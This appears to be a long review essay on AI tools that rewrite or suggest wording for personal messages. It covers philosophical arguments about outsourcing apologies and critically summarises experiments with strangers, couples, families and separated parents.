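Anger in a message can give the recipient useful information. Suppose a man texts his sister after their father's operation, "You weren't there. You're never there." A rewriting tool might turn this into "I found it hard to manage the operation alone, and I'd appreciate more help." The request is clearer, but he now sounds as if he has plenty of patience left. If he is close to giving up on her, she needs to know that.

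There are two different reasons to value the sender's effort. One is that effort is evidence. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a sincere apology must show both that the offender understands the injured person's needs and that they value the relationship enough not to repeat the offence. An accurate apology therefore fails if it is easy and offhand, as does a heartfelt one that misses what went wrong. AI can give someone who hasn't understood the offence an accurate description of it in seconds.

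The other reason is that writing the message is part of what the sender gives. According to the Prindle Institute (2023), writing a thank-you note is an act of appreciation, and putting your love into words is an act of love. If that's right, an outsourced love letter lacks something even if the recipient never finds out.

Which of these views is true matters in practice. If effort matters only as evidence, other evidence can replace it. A father who sends an AI-written apology for missing pickups can still show that he meant it by turning up on time for the next six months. If the writing is itself the act of care, his punctuality is welcome, but he still hasn't written the apology himself. Experiments that ask recipients what they think of AI-assisted messages can test the claim about evidence, but they can't settle whether writing is an act of care.

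The argument depends mostly on the claim that better wording isn't worth the loss, which is also its least supported claim. Newman herself proposes a milder rule. She suggests imagining that AI had written your wedding vows, and not using it if you would be uncomfortable telling your partner. A couple who happily tell each other about using ChatGPT would pass this test, so it seems more like a test of honesty than a reason to keep AI out.

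People also differ in how much they value using their own words. Wang and Luppi point out that the demand for people to write sincerely and in their own words belongs to a largely English-speaking, class-specific idea of intimacy shaped by therapy. A family that has always exchanged cards with printed verses may not feel that anything is lost when AI rewrites their messages.

### The philosophers' debate about outsourcing

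Philosophers were debating automated personal messages before large language models could write them well. In 2014 Evan Selinger criticised apps that automated affection, such as Romantimatic and BroApp. Romantimatic reminded people to text their partners and supplied ready-made messages. BroApp, which may have been a joke, texted a man's girlfriend for him so that he could spend more time with his friends.

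John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, reconstructs two of Selinger's objections. The simpler one is that deception is bad in a relationship and these apps encourage it. Danaher finds this objection weak because some white lies help a relationship and automation doesn't have to deceive anyone. If he schedules three affectionate messages on Monday to reach his partner during the week, he can mean all of them.

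He takes the other objection more seriously:

1. The real value of some messages is that they express, immediately and consciously, how the sender feels.
2. Automated messages are not immediate, conscious and intentional.
3. Therefore, automation undermines the real value of those messages.

Danaher replies that this covers only some messages. If his partner asks him to text when he arrives, she wants to know that he is safe, and how the text gets sent hardly matters. "I love you" is a harder case, because its value sometimes lies in his saying it at that moment and sometimes in his sincerity and how it makes her feel. Danaher advises using the assistant where content and effect matter most, provided nobody is misled, and staying involved often enough that it never takes over.

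Danaher also points out that people often act without thinking even when no software is involved. Someone who says "love you too" out of habit has skipped the same moment of conscious thought as someone whose app sends it. Critics could answer that thoughtless habits are just as bad, that people have more control over their habits, or that habits have deeper biological and cultural roots. Danaher doubts that the last two replies will persuade everyone. He concludes that the puzzle weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it.

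Selinger's objection has little force against a suggested rewrite that the sender reads with care. Mia's mother may think harder about the father while comparing two suggestions than she did when she typed her angry original, and she is present when the message goes out. The objection applies much better to automatic replacement. Danaher's defence works well for a man who decided in advance what he wanted to say, but less well for one who asks ChatGPT for "something firm but nice" and lets the output determine what he says.

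In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher considers whether people remain responsible for messages they outsource. Roughly, a person is responsible for an outcome if they cause it, understand it and will it. An app that carries out the user's intention can preserve these conditions or even strengthen them. But the more the content departs from what the user wants and intends, the less responsible they are for it.

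More recent work is about authorship. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, having an argument. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies and sends them. The replies match Jamie's intentions and are better than anything Jamie could have written. Kia is persuaded and they make peace.

Battisti thinks Jamie has still wronged Kia, but he rejects three obvious explanations. Secrecy isn't enough to explain the wrong, because Kia might object even if Jamie admitted using ChatGPT. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since nobody blames people who apologise well with hardly any effort. And Jamie may not lack commitment to the relationship, since someone who knows they express themselves badly might use ChatGPT because they care.

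Battisti's own explanation is a standard he calls second-person authenticity. Jamie must do the thinking and feeling that the apology requires, and the apology must fit the person Kia has come to know. Many other duties in a relationship can be handed to someone else. If you promised to mow the lawn and you are bad at it, your partner will probably be glad that you hired a gardener. But you can't hire a psychologist to comfort her for you when her sister dies, even if you are bad at comforting people. Battisti puts apologies in the same category as comfort.

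Battisti's rejection of effort is closer to Claessens's remark than their apparent conflict suggests. A gifted apologiser still has to think about what they did and whom they hurt, even if it comes easily. Battisti cares that Jamie goes through this process, however hard or easy Jamie finds it.

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, defends a more careful use of ChatGPT. In his version, Jamie refines the request, edits the result and becomes a kind of co-author. Jamie might find words they had lacked and learn from them. Lavazza also draws on Kant's view that an action has moral worth because the person recognises a duty, whether or not the action comes naturally. Jamie could deserve credit for using every available means to apologise properly.

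Battisti answered in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025). He grants that Jamie's effort to learn may be good for the relationship, but argues that Kia can't tell which parts of the apology came from Jamie, so at best she can postpone her judgement and see whether Jamie gets better at apologising. He also argues that Jamie has no duty to deliver the more polished apology, because people have a duty to do only what they can, and at that moment Jamie can manage only a plainer one.

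Battisti concedes that people may use AI to translate a message, correct its spelling, or talk through their own feelings before they talk to their partner. He also accepts asking ChatGPT whether part of a message is unclear or likely to be misunderstood. He would therefore accept a tool that told Mia's mother "again" might sound like an accusation, as well as most of what Wolfe and colleagues recommend.

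He sees much the same problem when a friend dictates your apology. He worries more about AI because it is always available and unlikely to refuse.

### Shared premises and open questions

Supporters of all three positions agree that wording matters and assume that nobody can delegate caring to a tool. Wolfe and colleagues say that generative AI cannot invest time, effort or attention in a relationship, and Bail's tool isn't meant to. All three positions are compatible with using a tool that corrects spelling, and none of the people discussed here defends sending a partner messages that the sender hasn't seen. They disagree mostly about who should compose the sentences.

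One question is whether rewriting helps. People who want AI to suggest wording have to believe it does, because a suggestion has little value if it doesn't improve the conversation. Their opponents can accept that rewriting has some benefit and still think the drawbacks outweigh it.

AI rewriting can also reduce the recipient's trust. Lost effort is less of a concern if recipients care mainly about what a message says. But if they think less of any message that AI might have helped write, even honest senders who wrote every word themselves could suffer.

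The approaches also differ in how well they preserve the sender's meaning. Supporters of suggested wording rely on the sender to notice when a rewrite has dropped a warning or added a feeling. Coaching reduces this risk because she writes the sentences herself, although a leading question could still influence what she says.

A woman who accepts a hundred good rewrites might learn the pattern and stop needing the tool, as Lavazza hopes for Jamie, or she might become unable to have a difficult conversation without it. The case for coaching depends most on whether people learn, because coaching that teaches them nothing is just a slower way to get a message written.

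The hardest question is when help becomes manipulation. Wanting to influence the other person can't be enough, because a mediator also chooses words for their effect, and someone might wait until after dinner to raise a difficult subject for the same reason. Still, the NVC trainers worry about people who use caring language to get their own way, and Hass says the people in her experiments felt guilty because they thought they were manipulating someone.

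## Do rewritten messages improve conversations between strangers?

Most controlled experiments on AI rewriting pair strangers. This is convenient because researchers can randomly give some of them an assistant and be fairly sure that nothing else differs between the two groups. The best-known experiments ran between 2021 and 2023 on models that are now very old, so their results are partly outdated.

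### Feeling understood

The fullest test is of the gun-policy chat tool that Bail helped to build. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in October 2022. They matched people who wanted stricter US gun laws to chat with strangers who thought the laws were about right or too strict, so some pairs may have disagreed only mildly.

The researchers randomly chose which conversations would include the assistant, which ran on GPT-3, and gave it to only one of the two people in each. The assistant held back that person's first message of more than four words, then did the same on every other turn. Each time, it offered three alternatives in random order: a restatement of the partner's view, an acknowledgement of it, and a politer version of the message. The sender could edit any of them.

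The assistant did this whether or not the message was hostile. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of people adding courtesy and acknowledgement to ordinary messages, and it provides less evidence about what happens when software catches an insult.

Senders accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The paper's counts are hard to reconcile, since it reports 1,798 accepted suggestions in one place and exactly half as many replaced messages (899) in another. But the numbers of people in chats of each length imply roughly 1,300 prompts, so the lower count also gives an acceptance rate of about two-thirds.

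After the chat, both people answered five questions about its quality, such as whether they felt heard and understood. Four more questions measured what the researchers call democratic reciprocity, meaning a willingness to listen to political opponents in general and respect their right to a view. The table compares people in assisted chats with people in unassisted chats.

| Outcome | Partner of the assisted sender | Assisted sender |
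|---|---|---|
| Rating of the conversation | About 4 percentage points higher | Not higher |
| Willingness to respect opponents | About 2.5 points higher | Higher by a similar amount |
| Views on gun policy | No extra change | No extra change |
| Effects nearly three months later | None found | None found |

Argyle and colleagues had predicted that both people would feel better understood. In hindsight, it makes sense that the senders didn't, because nobody was helping their partners acknowledge what the senders had said. It's more surprising that the senders became more willing to respect opponents. They may have been influenced by the words they chose to send, or by friendlier replies.

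Four points is a small effect. Even without the assistant, average ratings of the conversation were above 75% of the maximum, so most of these chats were going fairly well. The researchers point out that programmes run by people have effects of a similar size, and software is much cheaper to offer to millions of people. In the longest chats, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The effects also seemed largest when the two people disagreed most at the start, although the evidence for that is weaker.

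Many people left early, which complicates all these figures. A chat was supposed to continue until the sender had received four prompts, but only 698 participants (44%) were in chats that lasted that long. Comparing them with everyone in the unassisted chats would have been unfair, because people who stay in a conversation about guns are probably more patient than people who leave. So the researchers used the length of each unassisted chat to work out how many prompts it would have produced, and compared chats of equivalent length. The gains of 4 and 2.5 points are for partners in chats that reached at least one prompt.

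This method works only if the assistant didn't affect who stayed. If the pop-ups drove away the angriest senders, the remaining assisted chats would look friendlier for that reason alone. About 44% of people reached the end whether or not they had the assistant, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. Nearly everyone who left early still completed the final survey.

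People in the unassisted chats saw no pop-up at all. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the pop-up making senders stop and reread their messages, regardless of the content of the suggestions.

### Whether the content stayed the same

A tool could make a conversation more pleasant by getting people to concede points against their will. Argyle and colleagues checked for this by comparing the messages senders first typed with the versions they accepted. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement, and used "I" more.

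The researchers used software to sort the messages into topics, such as school safety or background checks, and compared the mix of topics before and after rewriting. The two were almost identical (chi-square 0.150, p = 1.00), so the rewriting didn't shift conversations away from guns and towards small talk.

But this is a weak test of whether a message keeps its meaning. "Ban every handgun" and "I understand why people want handguns, but I'd support tighter limits" would probably both count as messages about stricter gun laws, though the second is a much weaker demand. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which reports a much larger set of studies with 11,091 readers, treats this kind of shift as a problem.

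The lack of any extra change in policy views is better evidence. Making one side sound more reasonable could have persuaded the other, but apparently it didn't, at least in one short chat.

### Sounding more empathetic

In the most-cited trial of AI help with empathy, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 users of TalkLife between April and September 2021. TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their mental health and other users, usually untrained, reply.

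All 300 participants first received basic training in empathy. Each then replied to ten real posts, with 139 participants using an assistant called HAILEY and 161 writing without it. HAILEY used a model trained by trial and error to edit sentences so that they express more empathy. It could suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", or adding a new sentence. The writer decided whether to use the suggestion.

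Sharma and colleagues had other TalkLife users compare assisted with unassisted replies. These users found the assisted reply more empathetic 47% of the time, the unassisted one more empathetic 37% of the time, and the two equal the rest of the time. A computer model also scored each reply from 0 to 6 for expressed empathy. Assisted replies averaged 1.77 and unassisted ones 1.48, which is the 19.6% increase given in the paper's abstract.

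The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests. The difference was 0.29 on a six-point scale, which is a small effect statistically (Cohen's d = 0.24). Even the volunteers without AI scored 0.37 higher than the replies these posts had originally received on TalkLife, which averaged 1.11, presumably because the volunteers had just been trained or because caring people sign up for such studies. Sharma and colleagues read this as a sign that average users, who get no training, might gain more from HAILEY than the volunteers did, but it could equally be a reason to offer the training.

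The human comparison deserves more weight than the computer score. HAILEY's model learned to increase expressed empathy, which is also what the score measures, so a higher score partly confirms that the tool works as designed. The human and computer ratings also conflicted for another 30 people, who tried a version that only scored their drafts.

HAILEY seemed to help most when people found the replies hard to write. Among the 91 people who reported difficulty, assisted replies scored 38.9% higher than unassisted ones, compared with about 12% higher for everyone else. But Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty after the task, and HAILEY may have made the task feel easier. If so, the people who reported difficulty with it weren't comparable to those who reported difficulty without it. Experience of peer support gives a better comparison because participants were asked about it before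 the task. The increase was 33.7% among the 95 people who reported no experience and 12.5% among the rest.

These results don't show whether the replies made anyone feel better, because the people who had written the posts never saw them. The posts dated from 2012 to 2020, and the trial ran outside the platform for safety reasons. A higher score also doesn't necessarily make a reply more useful. Suppose someone had asked how to tell their boss about their panic attacks. Adding "That must be so hard" would probably raise a reply's score, but it wouldn't answer the question. Some of the volunteers said that empathy isn't always the most helpful response.

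Sharma and colleagues defend the measure by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. That link may not hold for HAILEY, which supplies wording without the close listening that usually precedes a therapist's perceptive remark. Clients may benefit from that listening as much as from the remark itself.

The tool also sometimes made wrong assumptions about the writer. One volunteer complained that its suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing" as the person asking for help, so accepting one would have meant telling a distressed stranger something false. People were fairly selective about using the tool, with 22% never consulting it and fewer than 3% consulting it every time and always using its suggestions.

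The most comparable later study that used a large language model has a similar gap. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coaching made people express more empathy, but its 968 participants were comforting a chatbot.

### How recipients respond

Several researchers have measured what recipients do, or say they would do, after reading a message. Tobias Heide-Jørgensen, Gregory Eady and Anne Rasmussen had people write a social media post about a political issue, then showed them a counterargument written by AI. According to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*, they used GPT-4 and tested 3,303 people in the UK and the US in July and August 2023.

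According to King's College London's summary, *The key to better online debate*, a respectful tone and a willingness to compromise could double the chance of a good reply, meaning one that gave reasons and avoided toxic language and partisan attacks. This supports the idea that one softer message can prevent the next hostile one. The University of Copenhagen (2025) added that a better tone doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes, which fits the gun-policy result. But a rewriting tool can't add a willingness to compromise without changing the sender's position.

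Advising people to sound more assertive can backfire. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) had 1,532 people imagine haggling over a bicycle repair and write the shop a one-sentence message. An assistant then advised some to sound friendlier, to make a good impression, and others to sound more assertive, to get a better offer. It didn't supply new wording, so anyone who took the advice had to rewrite the sentence themselves. The data are from 2023, and the AI was a small classifier that could only judge tone.

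Next, 408 people played the role of the shop and rated messages from before and after revision, without knowing that software had been involved. The friendlier revisions raised their agreement that they would enjoy working with the customer from about 3.8 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. The assertive revisions made them less willing to make concessions. Average ratings of that willingness fell from about 5.2 to 4.7 when the advice came from the AI and to 4.2 when it was generic.

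Hagedorn and colleagues expected the opposite, because anger had won concessions in earlier studies. They suggest that the people playing the shop had no deal to lose and could react to the rudeness. They tested concessions only for the assertive revisions, so nobody knows whether the friendlier customers would have got a cheaper repair.

The AI's own contribution was modest. In both writing experiments, just under 60% of people revised their message when the advice was tailored to what they had written, compared with 36% and 40% when it was generic. But once people had revised their message to sound friendlier, readers liked it equally well whichever kind of advice the writer had followed. Writers could evidently find kinder words themselves once prompted. This supports coaching, though it is easier to write kindly to an imaginary bicycle shop than to someone with whom the writer has a difficult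 history, such as an ex-husband.

### What the assistant is told to do

Two more recent experiments compared assistants with different instructions. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) had 482 people chat with someone who either shared their views or didn't. Some received "personalised" suggestions, which matched their own opinions and style. Others received "relational" suggestions, whose style also depended on whether the partner agreed with them.

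The pairs then played a game to measure trust. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma and the suggestions came from GPT-4, according to Shirado's slides, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025). Each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People normally cooperate more readily with those who agree with them. Personalised suggestions widened this gap, while relational ones closed it by raising cooperation between people who disagreed to the level found among people who agreed.

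Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, studied what happens when people can also choose whom to talk to. They registered their plan in advance and ran 60 online sessions with 557 people in July and August 2025. Participants discussed a divisive political topic in small chat rooms for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another room or start a new one.

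Nobody had AI help in a third of the sessions. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that stated the user's view firmly, as it had been instructed to do even if the view was divisive. In the rest, it suggested messages that kept to the user's view but acknowledged what others had said or looked for common ground.

The main measure was how much people sorted into rooms with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete sorting. With the relational suggestions, sorting fell by an average of 0.135, a significant difference from the sessions without AI (p = 0.004). Hardly anyone changed their opinion, and about a third of people changed rooms after each round in all three conditions, so the difference came from which rooms they moved to.

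The results for the other assistant are less clear. The paper's abstract describes greater clustering by opinion among people who had it, but on the main measure they didn't differ significantly from people without AI. The average opinions of different rooms did move further apart.

Huq and colleagues think tone caused the mixing. The relational assistant made messages more positive, and people who sent many positive messages tended to have more varied company in the next round. In sessions with this assistant, even the messages people wrote themselves were more positive than those in sessions without AI.

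Participants sent 96.3% of the AI suggestions they used without editing them, and wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own. The heaviest users of AI also sent the most messages, so the model's wording probably set much of the tone in their chat rooms.

Both experiments offered finished messages instead of rewriting a draft, so they are closer to ChatGPT writing a text from scratch than to OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant, but they are relevant to both. The same button can trigger an instruction like "help her say what she thinks" or one like "help her say it to *him*". If most people accept what they're offered, the provider's choice between those instructions could matter more than anything the sender does.

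### Older results and current models

No one seems to have directly replicated the gun-policy experiment with a current model. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper from September 2026, still cites the original to support its claim that suggested rephrasings help people understand each other. GPT-4o, the newest model used in these experiments on live chats between people, is far behind the models people have on their phones today.

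It's hard to predict how a replication would turn out. A 2026 model would write much better suggestions than GPT-3 did and would be less likely to misread the sender. But recipients today might suspect that a chatbot wrote "I really appreciate your perspective," while in 2022 they would probably have taken it as the sender's own phrase.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined replies to political posts in an online community. After ChatGPT arrived, replies became less hostile but more ideologically polarised. Hostility fell even in replies that a classifier judged to be written by people. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes at the time may explain part of the result, and classifiers sometimes misjudge who wrote a reply. Still, the results suggest that more polite replies don't necessarily mean people are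 getting closer.

Some disputes also need more than better wording. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) tested an AI that joins a dispute between a buyer and a seller as a third participant. The seller's emotions became less intense after the AI stepped in, and it suggested trade-offs far more often than human mediators did. If Mia's father can't get away from work on Tuesdays, swapping Tuesday for Thursday would help more than rephrasing the complaint, but a tool that only adjusts tone won't propose the swap.

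### People who share a past and a future

Strangers in a chat window have almost nothing but words to judge each other by, so "I can see how much you care about this" is decent evidence of goodwill. A wife whose husband has avoided the subject for a year has a lot of other evidence, and the same sentence from him may strike her as false. It could also mean more to her than to any stranger, because she has been waiting for it. We can't learn from experiments with strangers which reaction is more common.

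The quarrels are also different. Opponents on gun policy disagree about what the law should be, and each can honestly grant that the other is entitled to a view. Mia's mother is angry about something Mia's father did or failed to do. She would be right to refuse a version of her message that affirms his perspective on leaving a child waiting, even though he might welcome it.

Strangers can also leave a conversation. More than half of the people in the gun-policy experiment were in chats that ended early, and participants in Huq and colleagues' study could change rooms every few minutes. Separated parents have to keep texting each other, so they have more to gain from a better conversation. But they also have more reason to hold back, since anything they concede may come up again later.

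The longest follow-up in any of these experiments found no effect after three months. That's unsurprising for a single chat about guns, and Argyle and colleagues take it to mean that lasting effects would need continuing help. A couple might exchange thousands of messages in the same period. Small improvements could add up, or the recipient could grow tired of being told that their feelings are valid. Hagedorn and colleagues expect the long-term effect to depend partly on whether the tone seems authentic and stays consistent across conversations.

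Strangers never find out whether the other person meant what they wrote, but relatives usually do. If a woman texts her brother patiently all week and is still furious when she arrives on Saturday, he will probably believe the anger and read her next patient message differently.

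## Do they help couples, families and separated parents?

Chan and colleagues' trial of SpeakSoftly, the chat app that holds back hostile messages, seems to be the only study that gave couples live AI rewriting while they argued with each other. Its statistics come from 31 people. Separated parents are the main market for commercial tone tools, but there seems to be no independent trial of the tools with them.

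### Mock quarrels between real couples

Chan and colleagues advertised on social media for couples who often had verbally aggressive arguments by text. Twenty-one couples signed up and 18 finished. The researchers excluded five people whose screens were too small to show the chat and the AI's suggestions side by side. On average, the remaining 31 people were under 24 and had been with their partners for two and a half years.

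The couples argued about real disagreements, but not their worst ones. Each person listed possible topics, leaving out any they didn't want to discuss. The couple rated each topic for how upsetting it was, how much it threatened the relationship and how sensitive it had been in the past. The researchers discarded the topics with extreme scores and balanced the rest so that the average intensity of every session was a little over 12 out of 21.

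Over eight days, each couple had four text arguments of up to 16 minutes. The app did not intervene in one. In the others, it used Basic Reminder (a bare warning), Neutral Guide (an explanation and a suggested revision) or Empathetic Guide (the same help in a friendly voice, with rewards). Both partners filled in a questionnaire after each argument. The table gives the median scores on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks scores that were significantly higher than with no intervention.

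| What people reported | No intervention | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better communication, less aggression | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71* | 5.71* |
| Self-reflection and perspective-taking | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00* |
| Improved relationship quality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67* | 5.67* |

A gain of about 0.7 points from one short conversation would be well worth having, if it's real.

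The bare warning did not do significantly better than no intervention. Chan and colleagues explain this with the psychologist James Gross's distinction between reappraisal (seeing a situation differently before the emotion has fully formed) and suppression (hiding an emotion that is already there). A pause gives people time for reappraisal, but without guidance they may just suppress their anger. That's plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. Neutral Guide didn't score significantly higher than the warning on any of these measures, and Empathetic Guide did so only on the first two. A trial this small could also easily miss a modest benefit from a warning.

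I'm also not convinced that the warm tone mattered as much as Chan and colleagues claim. They conclude that people need an empathetic tone to change how they think as well as what they write, but the two guided modes didn't differ significantly on any measure, and 6.00 is very close to 5.83. The score also combines insight into oneself with understanding of one's partner, so we can't tell which improved. The interviews are stronger evidence for the warm version. About 70% of participants ranked it the most effective, and one said the neutral version felt "like solving a problem step-by-step".

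### How far to trust the scores

All the scores are self-reports, including those showing a drop in verbal aggression, although the app stored every message and the researchers could have counted insults. The participants also knew when the app was helping them, and they had volunteered because they wanted to argue better. Their ratings may have been generous overall, since they gave the system's effectiveness a median of 5 out of 7 in all four conditions, including the one in which it did nothing.

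Most of the 31 people rated the same conversation as their partner, but the analysis seems to treat them as unrelated individuals, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The order of the sessions is also unclear. The main text suggests that the researchers shuffled all four conditions, but a diagram caption mentions shuffling only the three modes. If the unassisted argument always came first, some of the improvement could come from practice.

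Both partners used the same mode at the same time, so each person's rating reflects both the help they got and the messages they received. We can't separate the two effects, which matters because a tool that senders like might do little for recipients.

Some of the hostility was also staged. One participant deliberately typed the harsh things they would say in a real fight to see how the app would reword them. They called this their most valuable lesson, and it may well have been, but the app wasn't interrupting real anger.

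### Real quarrels

Seven of the couples then used the app in their own arguments for four weeks. Chan and colleagues asked them to open it whenever they felt a conflict starting, though they could take any quarrel elsewhere if it was too private. The researchers included only people who got through three conflicts, one with each mode, so anyone who tried the app once and gave up wouldn't appear in the results. The study therefore covers about 21 quarrels, with none held without the app for comparison.

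The researchers considered this too little data for statistical tests and relied on interviews. Here people found the neutral version more practical. One said they might not have the patience to read long texts when emotions ran high. Chan and colleagues argue that the emotional language took more effort to process and that length wasn't the main problem, but the participants they quote complain about length. Either way, a furious person probably needs a short message.

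Participants rated these fights at 13.2 out of 21 on average, only a point above the mock quarrels, so they may not have been the couples' worst fights either.

The real quarrels also exposed a practical problem with SpeakSoftly, which is a separate web app. Three participants pointed out that people in a heated argument are unlikely to move it to another program. Built-in tools such as OurFamilyWizard's avoid this because the parents are already writing in the app. Two other participants noticed that the suggestions became repetitive in long conversations. The study ran from June to September 2025 on a small model, so a current model would probably repeat itself less.

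### Other AI help for couples

The larger trials of AI for couples have tested coaching rather than message rewriting. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* summarises one with 258 people who were having a relationship conflict that didn't involve abuse. Half had a single session with Amanda, a chatbot built on GPT-4o that helps people talk through a conflict. The other half did a writing task meant to help them resolve theirs. Both groups reported improvements that lasted at least two weeks, with no clear difference between the groups.

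Amanda's result is reasonable, but a notebook worked just as well. Everyone in the trial used one or the other, so some of the improvement may have come from the quarrels cooling down on their own. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, compared SpeakSoftly with arguing unaided, so we don't know whether it works better than writing about the argument for ten minutes first.

*ConflictLens* (2025) presents a rehearsal tool in which users annotate a past argument and then practise with a simulated partner. Its designers object that earlier rehearsal tools teach surface skills without addressing deeper patterns, such as withdrawing or giving in too readily. One could make the same objection to rewriting, because someone who goes silent for days after being criticised by their partner sends few messages that need softening.

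Couples may want AI help while messaging even if they distrust it. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026), researchers asked couples to design technology for their own relationships. One couple, who misunderstood each other by text but rarely in person, reacted badly to examples of AI tools because they worried that a language model would misread their emotions or make their conversations feel inauthentic. They still designed a messaging assistant, built on a language model, that would detect the start of a conflict and offer structured prompts. They wanted it to mediate rather than give advice. The example involves one couple and a hypothetical product, so it is evidence of interest at most.

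### Parents and children

The research on parents and children is even further from testing rewriting. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026) describes COMPASS, which supports parents during live conversations with their children. Some parents said it helped both them and their children control their emotions in tense moments. One recalled their child climbing onto their lap, just as in a storybook picture the system had made. These are the parents' own accounts, and their children might describe the conversations differently.

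*Role-Playing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Support Framework for Detecting and Addressing Family Communication Bias* (Harada, 2025) describes a system for families in which a parent's kind, well-meant remarks pressure a child to live up to an ideal and hide what they feel. A tone checker would probably miss the pressure in a remark like "I just know you'll get into medical school" because it isn't hostile. Harada's system uses several AI agents to look for this pressure and for the child's unexpressed feelings, then give feedback. But Harada built it on 30 Japanese dialogue scenarios, which can't show whether the feedback helps real families.

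Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Can AI Be a Good Assistant in Parent-Child Communication?*, come closest to comparing wordings. They asked 103 college students to rate two replies to a teenage girl who wants a mini skirt that her parents think is too short. Two professors and 20 students wrote one reply, and ChatGPT wrote the other. The human reply tells her the skirt isn't age-appropriate yet and, if she insists, to wear long biker shorts underneath. ChatGPT's reply praises her creativity, mentions "a bit" of concern and suggests looking for something stylish together.

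The students rated ChatGPT's reply as more supportive than the human one (6.19 against 5.48), but less honest (5.83 against 6.29) and slightly less competent. They found the two equally polite. We can't conclude much about AI in general from one pair of messages, and the raters were neither the girl nor her parents. Still, the difference in honesty is easy to understand, because ChatGPT's reply leaves out the parent's decision to say no.

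### Separated parents

The co-parenting app OurFamilyWizard says that its ToneMeter helps parents communicate "with less conflict and more civility". TalkingParents, another co-parenting app, says that its Writing Assist, launched in March 2026, uses methods "proven to reduce tension". These include Grey Rock, which means brief and factual replies, and Yellow Rock, which adds some warmth while keeping boundaries. Even if these methods work for people who learn them, software that applies them may not. OurFamilyWizard reports trial figures for rewritten messages and satisfied senders, but neither measures conflict.

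The main independent study of these apps, *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps* (Smyth, Payne and colleagues, 2023), tested their usability. In early 2022, 30 family mediators role-played hostile ex-couples on nine apps. They worked in pairs on timed tasks such as sending a message or setting up a schedule. They generally found messaging easy, but rated the apps overall between "poor" and "fair", and many became less enthusiastic about such apps after trying them.

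Three of the nine apps, including OurFamilyWizard, had language filters or tone monitors, but the study didn't rate those features separately. It also took place before the apps added generative rewriting. Smyth and colleagues didn't test the apps on separated parents because they thought it would be unethical without evidence that the apps worked. That's understandable, but it means the lack of testing becomes a reason not to test. Some Australian judges nevertheless order parents to use the apps.

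The Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a more recent guide by the same research group, still reports that no data exist on whether the apps are effective, though it mentions a small follow-up study suggesting that they can help parents in high-conflict situations set boundaries. It also warns that judges tend to prefer reading parents' raw messages to ones written with AI, so polishing every text for the court may be wasted effort.

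The British government paid for one such tool, the Sounding-Board Bot, through a fund for reducing conflict between parents. *AI tools to support co-parent communication* (2025), from the relationship support charity Relate, describes how the bot comments on a draft message to an ex-partner and suggests clearer, more empathetic wording. *Reducing Parental Conflict Challenge Fund* (Corrigan, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reviews lessons from the fund's eight projects.

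The bot had 577 visits, 124 of them in November 2024, near the end of the project. Relate couldn't measure parents' conflict before and after they used it. Instead it collected two interviews and 65 responses to a feedback form covering all its tools. The feedback was mostly positive, though some people wanted a second opinion before acting on a bot's suggestions. Towards the end of the project, Relate went into administration, a form of insolvency, and lost the staff who were promoting the bot. The project therefore doesn't show whether the idea works.

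According to the review's summary, many families reported less conflict and better communication. Those results came from projects in which people, not chatbots, worked with parents through mentoring, courses and counselling.

It's easy to make a similar mistake with Separating Better, an app by the charity OnePlusOne, which received money from the same fund. In July 2025, OnePlusOne's *App helps parents to have a smoother separation* (2025) announced that an evaluation had found the app was helping parents communicate better. A month later, OnePlusOne's *New message function released on Separating better app* (2025) announced a feature that checks the tone of a draft and suggests changes. The evaluation came before this feature, so it can't be evidence for the tone check.

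The evidence is shaky even for online courses for separated parents, which have been tested in trials. In their systematic review, *Analysing Content and Mechanisms of Action of Online Co-parenting Interventions*, Misquitta, Thorneloe and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often didn't explain how they had randomised participants and often lost many of them during the trial.

Comparing parents who use these tools with parents who don't would also be a mistake, because calmer messages among a tool's users could simply mean that calmer people chose it. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier interviews with 49 divorced parents in which the state of the relationship shaped how people used technology. Cooperative parents used it to make arrangements easier, while hostile ones used it strategically, for example to withhold information or limit the other parent's say.

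Wording may matter to separated parents. In one project reviewed by Corrigan and colleagues, parents often blamed solicitors' letters for making conflict worse because the language was inflammatory. But the same project found that a court agreement didn't end the conflict and that a new partner often made it worse, which are problems that rewriting messages won't fix.

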